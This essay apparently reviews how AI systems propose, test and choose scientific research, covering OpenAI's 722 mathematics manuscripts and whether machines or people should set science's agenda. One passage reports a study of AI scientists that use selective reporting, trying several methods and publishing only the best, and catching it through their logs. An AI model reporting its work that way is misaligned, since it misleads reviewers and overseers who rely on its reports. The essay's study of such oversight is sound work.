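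Even a sample that reveals no bias gives only a rough estimate of how much the system has missed. If the laboratory found three good compounds in 98 random tests, the number among all 980 could plausibly be from about 7 to about 80. The laboratory could narrow the range by testing compounds from every part of the ranking and measuring how the hit rate falls as the score worsens. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a search of 138 million molecules in which researchers used this method to estimate that one in 873, or about 158,000 molecules, would bind to their target at a useful strength, which is far more than anyone could test.

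### When the measuring instrument has learned too

So far, the tests have at least been independent of the model. The score a network gives a drug doesn't affect whether a bacterium grows when exposed to it. But scientists increasingly use AI in their measurements as well, which brings opaque models back into the context of justification.

Žliobaitė's *AI in Science: When Measurement Instruments Learn* contrasts learned instruments with ordinary ones, which engineers build around a known physical process. A learned instrument, such as a program that estimates the health of cells from photographs, gets its rule from training data. The choice of training photographs and labels becomes part of the measuring procedure, even though the biologist using the program may never see them.

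This weakens some of the usual safeguards. Calibration, like a benchmark score, covers only the kind of images in the calibration set. Replication also becomes harder to interpret. Two laboratories with nominally the same program may have versions trained on different data, so they can disagree even if both did the experiment properly. Laboratories with identical versions may agree because they share an error. Peer reviewers can read the reported accuracy but often can't examine the assumptions the program picked up in training.

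Žliobaitė wants scientists to keep using these safeguards but doesn't think they are enough on their own. Her argument is conceptual, and she doesn't measure how often learned instruments mislead anyone. These instruments can also be very accurate. But if the proposal and the measurement depend on similar training data, the test is no longer independent, which is a problem for Duede's defence.

A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory whose claims of novelty other chemists disputed, used machine learning to plan its experiments and interpret the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it as an example of the pitfalls of such work in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. Part of the dispute was over whether the X-ray patterns identified the compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, agreed that a person could analyse the patterns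 better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (quoted in Chemistry World).

*Nature* later published a correction, summarised on the news site Briefly. People reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed the system's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes, while the other four remained inconclusive. According to the correction, "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The system had therefore identified compounds fairly well, but readers could be confident of this only after people had checked its work by another method.

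### One system in every role

An AI scientist can propose a hypothesis, test it on a computer and review the resulting paper. If the same model does all three jobs, its mistakes as a reviewer may match its mistakes as an author. Suppose 20 of a system's 100 findings are wrong. An independent reviewer who misses one wrong finding in ten would let two through on average. But if half of the wrong findings come from a misconception that the reviewer shares, it would miss all ten of those and, on average, one of the other ten, so 11 wrong findings would pass review.

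A different model, or a person, may not share the misconception, but even an independent reviewer needs more than the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports a test in which a language model looked for common faults in the work of AI scientists. When the model had only the finished paper, it was right about data leakage 45.5% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 80% when it could also read the system's logs and code. For selective reporting, where a system tries several methods and publishes only the best result, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%.

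These records help a reviewer without revealing how the model thinks. A log can show that a system tried nine methods and reported one, even if nobody can explain why it tried those nine. Some of the damage from hidden reasoning is therefore avoidable, as long as someone outside the loop reads the logs. A reviewer could still miss three cases in ten. The logs also list only what the system did, so they omit good hypotheses it never considered.

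### When testing is enough

Duede's reassurance is strongest when a laboratory can test every candidate by a method that doesn't rely on the model. If a system ranks 30 compounds and each test takes an hour, a bad ranking only delays the good ones by a few days. The knot theorem can also be trusted, because anyone with the training can check the proof, though the proof doesn't show that this was the best connection to look for.

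With longer lists, the answer depends on what a test costs. At $50 each, the 98 random tests in the example would cost $4,900, which many laboratories could afford as a check on the system. At $100,000 each, they would cost $9.8 million and find about three good compounds. Few laboratories would pay that, so most would probably judge the system by its hit rate alone.

When each hypothesis needs a large clinical trial or a new telescope, scientists in a field may test only a handful in a decade. That is too few to estimate the hit rate with any confidence, and they may never test the lower-ranked candidates. They therefore have to judge the ranking mostly by the reasons for it, before any results arrive.

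## What do scientists lose when they cannot reconstruct the reasons?

Knowing the reasons behind a hypothesis helps scientists decide whether to test it, and remains useful after they have the result. A field that collects correct answers without the reasons for them may not understand what it has found. Its members may also fail to notice what an AI system passed over, and over time they may get worse at choosing problems themselves. Mathematicians now have hundreds of possible examples of the loss of understanding to debate. There is less evidence for the other two losses, and the evidence that scientists get worse at choosing problems is mostly indirect.

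### Knowing that and knowing why

Six colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Anyone can know this by taking a mathematician's word for it, but they need the argument to understand why it is true. Every flat map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. That country can be coloured last, because its neighbours use at most five colours, which leaves at least one of the six free. The same reasoning then applies to the rest of the map, one country at a time.

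Someone who has followed this argument can test it on other problems. On a map drawn on a doughnut, some country always has six or fewer neighbours, so she can work out that seven colours are enough there. She can also see why the argument doesn't prove that five colours are enough on a flat map, since a country's five neighbours might use all of them. Someone who only took the mathematician's word can't work out either answer, however trustworthy the mathematician is.

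Heidari and Mohseni base their case for human science on this difference. They argue that testimony can pass on knowledge, but that understanding requires a person to grasp something for themselves. They want a scientific community to be able to explain its claims, challenge them, and keep the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI system. No single member has to do all of this, so Hardwig's 99 physicists could meet this standard as a group.

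They call a finding verified if someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof, and understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. The difference matters for a research agenda because knowing why a result holds helps scientists find further questions. For example, the argument that six colours are enough for any flat map makes maps on a doughnut a natural next case, which would seem arbitrary to someone who knew only the number six.

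Four colours are enough to colour any flat map, but nobody could prove it until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map, which would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. The computer checked that replacing any of these arrangements with a smaller one would leave a smaller map that still needs five colours. That contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

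Nobody could check by hand all the cases in Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem, and mathematicians debated whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown that it was true. According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. There is a short argument that six colors are enough for any map, but mathematicians still had none as short for four. A proof from an AI system may be harder to accept, because people may not understand its strategy.

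### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced by a model it had not released. They cover 372 families of related results, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some would be spectacular if they hold up. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. A human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. (The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics.)

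Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* counts only about 300 results that had a second version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Many of the results had therefore not yet been verified, let alone understood.

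A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt about correctness either. The computer checks that a formal statement follows from formal definitions, but a person still has to check that the statement and definitions match the paper's claims. Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, made this point at a symposium that spring, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London added that the existing libraries of formal mathematics have many gaps, so an AI system may have to write missing definitions and can get them wrong.

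The symposium also produced a good test of whether people understand a finding. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said that what counts is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". He calls the work of reaching that point proof digestion, which includes simplifying a proof and connecting it to earlier results and future directions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agreed that people can't outsource understanding, even if they may soon outsource thinking.

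At least some of the manuscripts are far from passing Tao's test. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. This is one reader's opinion of one paper, and a badly written proof may still contain a clear idea. OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases and says it will fund workshops on understanding major results.

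Outsiders also have little evidence of how the model found its proofs. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families, but not the prompts or the model's name. The company said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). His objection is fair, but it concerns how the model works, and a mathematician can understand a proof without knowing how anyone found it, as with the knot theorem.

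The loss of understanding may be temporary. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an earlier AI-generated result, a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, has already inspired further work. But if mathematicians can digest 100 results a year and models produce 500, the backlog grows by 400 every year, even if each result is intelligible in principle.

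For now, explaining a proof that a machine has found also earns less credit than finding one. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard later in October to discuss how research should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives as the relative merits of different kinds of work shift, and creating more ways to publish exposition.

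Some mathematicians object to more than the presentation. Before the release, AGMAI, an advisory group that OpenAI had helped to assemble, asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) also restates the long-standing norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The Association for Human Mathematics, which reportedly has 752 members, rejected the release and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. According to The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association's members had already pledged not to work with commercial AI companies, so its reaction is weak evidence of what most mathematicians think.

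### Who chose the problems?

According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation and published the results it considered significant enough. Mathematicians had posed the famous problems long before, including one in operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. As far as outsiders can tell, then, the model didn't set its own agenda. OpenAI selected from questions people had already asked, and later chose which answers to publish.

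Press reports give the number of problems but not how OpenAI picked them. The company says it expanded these evaluations because its models had outgrown its existing mathematics benchmarks. That suggests it needed problems that would test the model, which are not necessarily the ones whose solutions would help mathematicians most. Rivalry also played a part, since OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

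Four months before the release, a working group of mathematicians, philosophers and other scholars had warned about this kind of influence in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration describes proof as valuable both because it gives certainty and because it shows why a conclusion is true.

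According to the declaration, AI companies are drawn to mathematics because a computer can check formal proofs without human help, so developers can generate vast numbers of problems and train their models on the results. Alper and colleagues fear that mathematicians will come to favour questions because they suit automation, rather than because experts think them significant, and that some understanding of the field may be lost for good.

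The release is consistent with this fear but doesn't confirm it. Mathematicians would have put some of the solved problems near the top of any list, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare the 4,000 with the problems it left out. But the release has changed the work of people who were already studying some of these problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said it had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware. He isn't neutral, since he has accused OpenAI of using his unpublished ideas in an earlier proof, which the company denies. Still, a doctoral student whose problem now has a correct but unreadable solution has to choose between explaining the machine's proof and finding a new problem.

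### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium that way. If an AI system found a drug that cured a common cancer and trials confirmed it, it would be wrong to withhold the drug until someone could explain it. Heidari and Mohseni agree, and would let doctors use such a treatment while researchers work out the mechanism, as long as papers labelled it as verified but not yet understood.

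They also admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works could have gone into finding another. But people who know why a drug works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail and a better idea of what to try next. Without knowing the mechanism, chemists who want a safer version have to rely more on trial and error or on further suggestions from the system.

For urgent medical problems, a verified answer has most of the value, so scientists seem to lose little when they cannot reconstruct the reasons behind it. They lose more in pure mathematics, where they usually want a proof for what they can learn from it. Most sciences lie somewhere between the two, so how much a missing explanation matters depends on what people wanted the answer for.

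### Questions that nobody misses

Mathematicians who can't read a proof at least know that they don't understand it. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worry that scientists who use AI tools may not notice when they don't understand something. Their 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describes three illusions that these tools could encourage.

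One risk is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something in more detail than they do. A biologist whose program predicts with 97% accuracy which cells will die may feel that she understands cell death, though the program's predictions may rely on something that has little to do with the cause. In experiments, people who read that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, without any basis. People who searched the internet for explanations also overestimated what they knew, as did students who answered test questions with AI help. Most of these participants were not scientists judging their own field, where one would hope for more caution, but Messeri and Crockett also cite work suggesting that scientists overestimate the depth of their understanding.

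The illusion of exploratory breadth matters more for research agendas. Scientists who have it believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Suppose psychologists start using language models in place of human participants. A model can fill in a thousand questionnaires in an afternoon, but researchers can't use it to observe whether someone helps a stranger who has dropped her shopping. There would be more studies of what people say and fewer of what they do, though nobody had decided that behaviour was less interesting.

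Something like this happened when psychologists moved their studies online, where questionnaires are easy to run, and used fewer measures of behaviour. Messeri and Crockett cite this shift as a precedent. It is a good precedent for the narrowing but a weaker one for the illusion, because social scientists noticed the shift and published papers about it.

The third is the illusion of objectivity, the belief that an AI tool has no point of view or can represent everyone's. SciMuse's scores, for example, reflect the tastes of the group leaders whose ratings it learned from, but a scientist who sees only the scores could easily mistake them for a neutral measure of interest. Messeri and Crockett report that the topics scientists choose correlate with their race and gender. If one tool's preferences replaced those of a varied group of people, topics that only some of those people were likely to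 suggest might be missed.

Later studies give mixed support to the idea that AI tools narrow science. Papers that use AI cover a smaller range of topics than others, and AI agents tend to propose similar ideas, but AlphaFold drew biologists towards neglected proteins. None of these studies examined what scientists thought they were covering, so they can show that the search narrowed but not that scientists had an illusion of breadth. The researchers Gautam and Choi observed were fairly wary of AI tools, which is slight evidence against such an illusion, but there were only 15 of them.

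The crystal experiments suggest that a good hit rate could strengthen the illusion by making a narrow search look complete. Researchers could test for the illusion directly by asking scientists to list important questions in their field that a tool can't help with, then asking again after they have used it for a year. If the lists got shorter while the tool stayed the same, that would be some evidence that the scientists had become less aware of its limits.

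Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to solve the problem, since people may trust a more convincing tool even more. Heidari and Mohseni are more hopeful about the range of ideas and suggest that a capable system might deliberately vary its assumptions and methods. That could widen the list of hypotheses, but someone who knows the field well would still have to notice which kinds of question never appear on it.

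### Losing the skill of choosing

Ting and colleagues borrow a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems from Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI. A well-structured problem has a clear goal, known methods and an obvious test of success. With an ill-structured problem, someone first has to work out what the problem is. Ting and colleagues warn that scientists who stop solving problems may also lose the expertise they need to find them. This would be a risk of giving the solving to AI and leaving the finding to people, which is otherwise an attractive division of labour.

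*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) explains how people acquire that expertise. A doctoral supervisor passes on a sense of which questions are worth asking and when a result looks wrong. Nobody can write all of this down, so students learn it by working alongside someone who has it. Jeannot fears that if an AI system does in hours what a student does in three years, universities will train fewer students and buy more computing. After a generation, few people would be able to correct the systems. This prediction is based on universities' incentives, not on a measured trend.

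The most relevant experiment concerns programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant, had all the developers complete the same tasks with Trio, and then quizzed them without AI. The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. According to Heidari and Mohseni's summary, AI help impaired conceptual understanding and debugging without saving significant time.

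Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, did the study, and the result is unflattering to its product.

The experiment is decent evidence that people learn less about a task when a machine does it for them. It is less direct evidence about research agendas, because Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library after a single session, while scientists learn to choose problems over many years, partly by choosing badly. Students who hand over the analysis might plausibly never find out which questions turn out to be poor ones once the data arrive, but there seems to be no comparable experiment on choosing problems. Researchers would have to follow students for years,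 vary how much of the work AI did for them, and compare the projects they later chose without it.

Science has also survived the loss of many skills. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does, and few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on. Ting and colleagues recall that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed simulations as not "real" theory, but simulations are now an accepted way to study galaxies. Ting and colleagues think opaque AI models may become accepted too.

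Heidari and Mohseni answer that when researchers gave up skills in the past, other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually took them over, so there was still somebody to question. They add that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can take over the judging as well. The second point is the stronger one here, because someone who has lost the ability to choose problems also can't tell whether a system is choosing them well. By contrast, a physicist who can't do long division by hand can still tell whether a calculation was worth doing.

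Chess offers some encouraging evidence that AI can teach experts as well as replace them. Jeannot uses chess engines as a warning, since even grandmasters can't always explain an engine's moves and trust them because the engine wins. But players also study those moves. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and showed example positions to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving similar ones. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that experts can learn from a system that can't provide explanations in words.

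In the same way, a student could perhaps learn from an AI system how to choose problems. But a chess player who tries an engine's idea finds out within hours whether it works, while a student who learns to pick problems the way a model does may need ten years to find out whether they were worth studying, and may never learn what the other problems would have yielded.

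## Who should decide what science studies?

Being good at choosing problems doesn't give anyone the right to choose them for everyone else. A physicist may know which experiment would advance her field the most, but the taxpayers who fund her may still prefer to spend the money on malaria. Some people would leave the choice to scientists, some would give the public a say, and some would hand much of it to machines. In practice, whoever pays for the research or builds the tools has much of the power.

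### The Republic of Science

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for leaving the choice to scientists. He imagined a group of helpers who have to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces, few pieces in any one share will fit together. The helpers do best working on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that when one fits a piece, the others can look for the next step. If one person directed them all, the group would be no more effective than that person alone.

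Polanyi thought that science works like a market. Scientists read each other's results and choose their next problems accordingly, much as producers respond to prices. He believed this was the most efficient arrangement possible, provided that the most competent person takes each step. He thought central direction would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

Scientists discipline this freedom by judging each other's work for plausibility, originality and scientific value. Scientific value depends on the work's accuracy, its importance for theory and the interest of its subject. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlaps connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Polanyi wanted grants to follow the resulting shared opinion, whoever supplied the money.

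Michael Polanyi thought it impossible to steer science towards useful ends because nobody can foresee what will be useful. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

The example supports only part of Polanyi's case. Nobody could have commissioned relativity to get a bomb, but a large government project built the bomb. Polanyi deliberately left industrial and government laboratories out of his argument, and he accepted that scientists might willingly work on public tasks in an emergency. His case is therefore strongest for basic research.

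Polanyi also cited a historical test. In 1945 the committee that advised on British university funding asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, but they had almost no effect. Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority can't improve much on scientists' own choices. But universities seem to have been free to ignore the recommendations, so the episode is weak evidence of what a determined authority could do.

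### When every helper asks the same adviser

Polanyi's argument requires the helpers to look at the puzzle for themselves. Suppose the same program now tells every helper which piece to try next. Nobody has to obey it, but if most helpers usually do, the group is nearly back to having one director.

If five laboratories are working on a problem with five possible approaches, only one of which works, they are certain to find it by each trying a different one. If each picks independently at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five follow a program whose top choice is right half the time, the chance falls to 50%, even though the program is much better than a random guess.

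Each laboratory would still have good reason to follow the program, because a 50% chance is better than a 20% chance. The philosopher Philip Kitcher described this kind of conflict in 1990, long before research recommenders existed. A choice that is reasonable for each scientist can be bad for the field, which needs some people to work on the less promising approaches.

Tang and Yang found that AI agents' ideas bunch together more than human papers do, so the risk is more than hypothetical. Scientists also shared opinions before AI. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that would have been revolutionary if correct, and according to Polanyi, his colleagues ignored them. They appear to have been right to do so. But thousands of people held those shared opinions, and each could change their mind separately. When a company updates a model, every laboratory that uses it gets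 different advice on the same day.

A developer could reply that the program should give each of the five laboratories a different approach. That would make success certain again, but it would also make the program a central authority of the kind Polanyi opposed, partly because no single mind can understand more than a tiny part of science. AI systems may not have this limitation. In Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam, says that AI systems have read every paper in the world a thousand times. He is exaggerating, but they have read far more papers than any person has.

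This is a serious problem for Polanyi's argument, at least for knowledge that scientists have published. But he also argued that scientists can't fully write down their methods and have to pass them on from master to apprentice. A program that learned from papers would lack whatever they leave out, including most failed experiments. Polanyi's case is therefore strongest in fields where much of what matters is known only in laboratories.

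### A say for the public

Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) makes the best-known case that the public should decide. There are infinitely many truths, and most aren't worth anyone's time. Kitcher compares science to map-making. A tourist and a sewer engineer need different maps of the same city, and both maps can be accurate. Nature doesn't determine which questions scientists should ask, just as the city doesn't determine which map someone should draw. As Heidari and Mohseni summarise his view, people affected by research decide through deliberation what counts as significant.

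Kitcher calls science well ordered if its agenda matches the one an ideal deliberation would produce. Representatives of different points of view would begin with their own preferences. Scientists would tell them what various lines of research might achieve and how likely each was to succeed. The representatives would also learn about one another's needs, revise their preferences and agree on priorities, or vote if they couldn't agree. Kitcher meant this as a standard for judging real agendas and did not expect anyone to hold such a meeting. He also rejected a simple popular vote, because uninformed voters would neglect research whose value they couldn't see.

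The public pays for much of science and has to live with the results. Scientists also tend to come from a fairly narrow part of society and can easily overlook problems that they and their neighbours don't have. Polanyi would object that the representatives can't predict what will be useful. But scientists could explain this to them, and they might then decide to leave most of physics to the physicists. In that case Polanyi and Kitcher would want much the same research and disagree only about whether scientists have their freedom by right or because the public grants it.

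Helen Longino, another American philosopher, was more concerned with who takes part in the argument. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she holds that science becomes objective when people with different assumptions criticise each other. One of her examples is early humans' chipped stones. Anthropologists who believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution took them for hunting tools. Others pointed out that women could have used the stones to gather and prepare plants. The stones fitted both accounts, so it took someone with different assumptions to notice that the hunting account depended on an assumption.

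Suppose the anthropologists on both sides had asked the same language model what to study next. If it had been trained mostly on papers about hunting, it might have led both sides to more questions about hunting. A citizens' panel that relied on the model for background information would have the same problem. More people would have a say, but their assumptions might be no more varied.

### Machines that set their own goals

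People who want to give machines a large role think that humans hold science back. In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody can keep up with the literature, and that a thorough investigation often needs 10 or 100 times as many experiments as people can manage. Scientists also select convenient data, follow fashion and chase grants. Some subjects, such as new fundamental physics, may be too difficult for people to advance alone.

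Zenil and colleagues want algorithms that are "able to set their own goals and experiments". People would first indicate what kind of research is meaningful, and the system would then explore further, including areas that human scientists might never reach. Their best point is that a system restricted to human interests might miss results that people would have wanted. Someone trying to solve practical problems would not have started with many of the questions that later proved useful.

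King and the Japanese biologist Hiroaki Kitano are among the paper's authors. Kitano also proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build an AI and robotic system by 2050 that can do science at the level of a Nobel Prize winner. King expects AI to generate research questions and direct research "sooner or later", but says it isn't close. Current systems can produce good ideas within a narrow area, often better than a person's, but they lack a broader view. He sees nothing in them like the puzzle about electricity and magnets that opens Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity.

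King wants such machines mainly because of hunger, disease and climate change. He thinks countries could already solve these problems by sharing what they have, but he sees no prospect of that, so he puts his hope in more efficient science. If one machine could work at the level of a Nobel laureate, people could build a million. This is a strong argument for making science faster, but it has little bearing on who should choose the questions. A million copies with the same preferences might also explore a narrower range of questions than a thousand people who disagree would.

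Other scientists defend machine-chosen topics on the basis of results. *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) presents a debate among four groups of researchers. One group, led by Eric Schulz, thinks no one should stop an AI system from choosing topics if it has picked fruitful ones in the past and stays within legal and ethical limits. They argue that choosing topics is hard and scientists should take any help they can get. That is reasonable if people agree on what counts as fruitful, but they often don't.

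Few of these writers would remove people altogether. Zenil and colleagues say that machines could run the small cycles of hypothesis and experiment, but that human curiosity and human problems drive the larger cycle that supplies the questions. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026) reports on a newer review led by Hector Zenil, which still presents collaboration between people and machines as the preferred outcome. But Zenil also says people may one day have to choose between keeping science within human comprehension and letting machines go further.

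### Curiosity as a formula

A machine that sets its own goals needs a way to choose between them. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, suggest that philosophers and AI researchers should define curiosity, surprise and interest as quantities a computer can calculate. They want these definitions to be "nonanthropocentric", meaning they apply to people and machines alike.

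Programmers can already give a program a simple form of curiosity by rewarding it for actions whose consequences it predicts badly, so that it keeps trying unfamiliar things. Programs trained this way have learned to play many computer games without using the score. A well-known weakness is that such a program may stay in front of a television showing random static forever, because it can never predict the next picture.

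Surprise has two common definitions. Shannon's surprisal measures how improbable a result was. Bayesian surprise measures how much the result changes the program's beliefs about the hypotheses h:

surprisal = −log₂ P(result)

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | result) × log₂ [P(h | result) / P(h)]

Each frame of static might have a probability of one in a thousand, which gives a surprisal of about 10 bits. But if the frame is equally probable under every hypothesis, its Bayesian surprise is zero, because it doesn't change the probability of any of them. Suppose a program assigns even odds to two hypotheses about a drug, and a result has a 90% probability under one and 10% under the other. The surprisal is only 1 bit, because the result had a 50% probability overall. But the result shifts the odds from 50:50 to 90:10, which gives a Bayesian surprise of about 0.53 bits. Bayesian surprise is the better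 guide for a scientist.

Bayesian surprise doesn't distinguish important questions from trivial ones. Suppose the program assigns a 50% probability both to a drug curing malaria and to a beach having an even number of grains of sand. A conclusive answer to either question would produce exactly 1 bit of Bayesian surprise.

Programmers could improve the formula by counting how many other beliefs an answer would change. The sand would then drop to the bottom of the list, because nothing else depends on it. But a trial of a drug that could save many lives might also drop, if it wouldn't teach biologists much. The formula could work quite well for basic science, where people mostly want to learn something new. For medicine, someone has to add the value of saving lives to it.

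Interest is even harder to define. Psychologists often describe something as interesting if it is new and complex but seems understandable. Krenn and Champion admit that even with SciMuse's ratings, they can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting. They don't propose to let such formulas set the whole agenda. Even in a future with successful artificial scientists, they expect people to set the broad directions and divide resources according to society's goals. They also warn that hidden biases in the design of artificial scientists could leave whole areas unexplored.

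### If an AI knew our values perfectly

Even people who agree that lives and other human concerns matter can raise the hardest objection to keeping people in charge. Scientists and funders choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. If an AI system knew exactly what everyone valued, it might serve the public better than scientists and funders do, so perhaps it should choose the questions instead.

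Heidari and Mohseni accept the premise and answer with an analogy. If a computer could predict the result of an election with certainty, announcing the winner still wouldn't replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens who have deliberated and voted. They think that decisions about which questions science should pursue get their authority in the same way. An AI system may collect preferences and propose an agenda, but people must set the standards for judging it, have reasons for what they adopt and be able to reject the rest. (This is the "human direction" half of their test for delegating research.)

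The analogy works less well for science as it is now. Citizens lose a vote when a government cancels an election, but if a perfect adviser replaced a panel of eight professors, the professors would lose their influence and the average citizen would have about as little say as before. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this is a reason to include more people in decisions about research. They are right about the goal, but their reply doesn't show that the professors have a better claim to decide than the adviser does in the meantime. The professors' main advantage is that someone can question and replace them.

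Even perfect knowledge of everyone's values might not settle what science should study, for example if three groups of equal size ranked three areas of research differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Cancer | Crops | Cosmology |
| Farmers | Crops | Cosmology | Cancer |
| Astronomers | Cosmology | Cancer | Crops |

Two out of three groups prefer cancer research to crop research, two prefer crop research to cosmology, and two prefer cosmology to cancer research. Whichever area the adviser picks, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century, and more information about the three rankings won't remove it.

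The adviser could also measure how strongly people feel and add up the results. But that would favour people with intense preferences, and not everyone would consider it fair. People also disagree about which rule the adviser should use to combine their values, so somebody has to decide, and a vote or a negotiation can settle that in a way a prediction can't.

Values also change, partly because people argue about them. In one of the four contributions collected by Binz and colleagues, Matthew Botvinick, of Google DeepMind, and Samuel Gershman note that scientists no longer treat homosexuality as a disorder or study genetics to advance eugenics. An adviser with perfect knowledge of American values in 1950 might have recommended research into curing homosexuality. Botvinick and Gershman would accept AI as a partner in deliberation, but they object to letting a system that matches today's values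 govern how those values develop.

A defender could say that a perfect adviser would know what people would think after a long and fair debate. In 1950 it would have recommended against the research, which might have prevented a good deal of suffering. It would be stubborn to ignore such advice. But most people in 1950 would have had no way to tell this adviser from a faulty one. They would have needed to hear its arguments and be persuaded, which is much of what deliberation is.

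### The cost of waiting

Deliberation takes time, and in medicine a delay can lead to deaths. Suppose that a disease kills 20,000 people a year and that a cure will arrive a fixed number of years after research begins. A public consultation that delays the research by six months would then cause about 10,000 deaths that an adviser would have prevented by choosing at once.

There is a strong reason not to consult the public about everything. Once a country has made a disease a priority, a public debate about which of thirty mechanisms to test first doesn't help patients, and they would lose nothing if an AI system chose well. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can delegate many routine choices and keep full deliberation for important ones, as legislatures do. In an exceptional emergency, they would even let researchers postpone understanding their results if the public's representatives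 openly agreed, though people would still choose the goals.

The example is less persuasive about the choice between diseases. This year's research can continue while people debate next year's priorities. And if the money goes to one disease, patients with another will wait longer, however quickly someone decides. The adviser could predict how many lives each choice would save, but that wouldn't settle whether to count lives or years of life, or whether the sickest patients should come first. People disagree about these questions for the same reasons they disagree about the three research areas.

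### Who owns the adviser?

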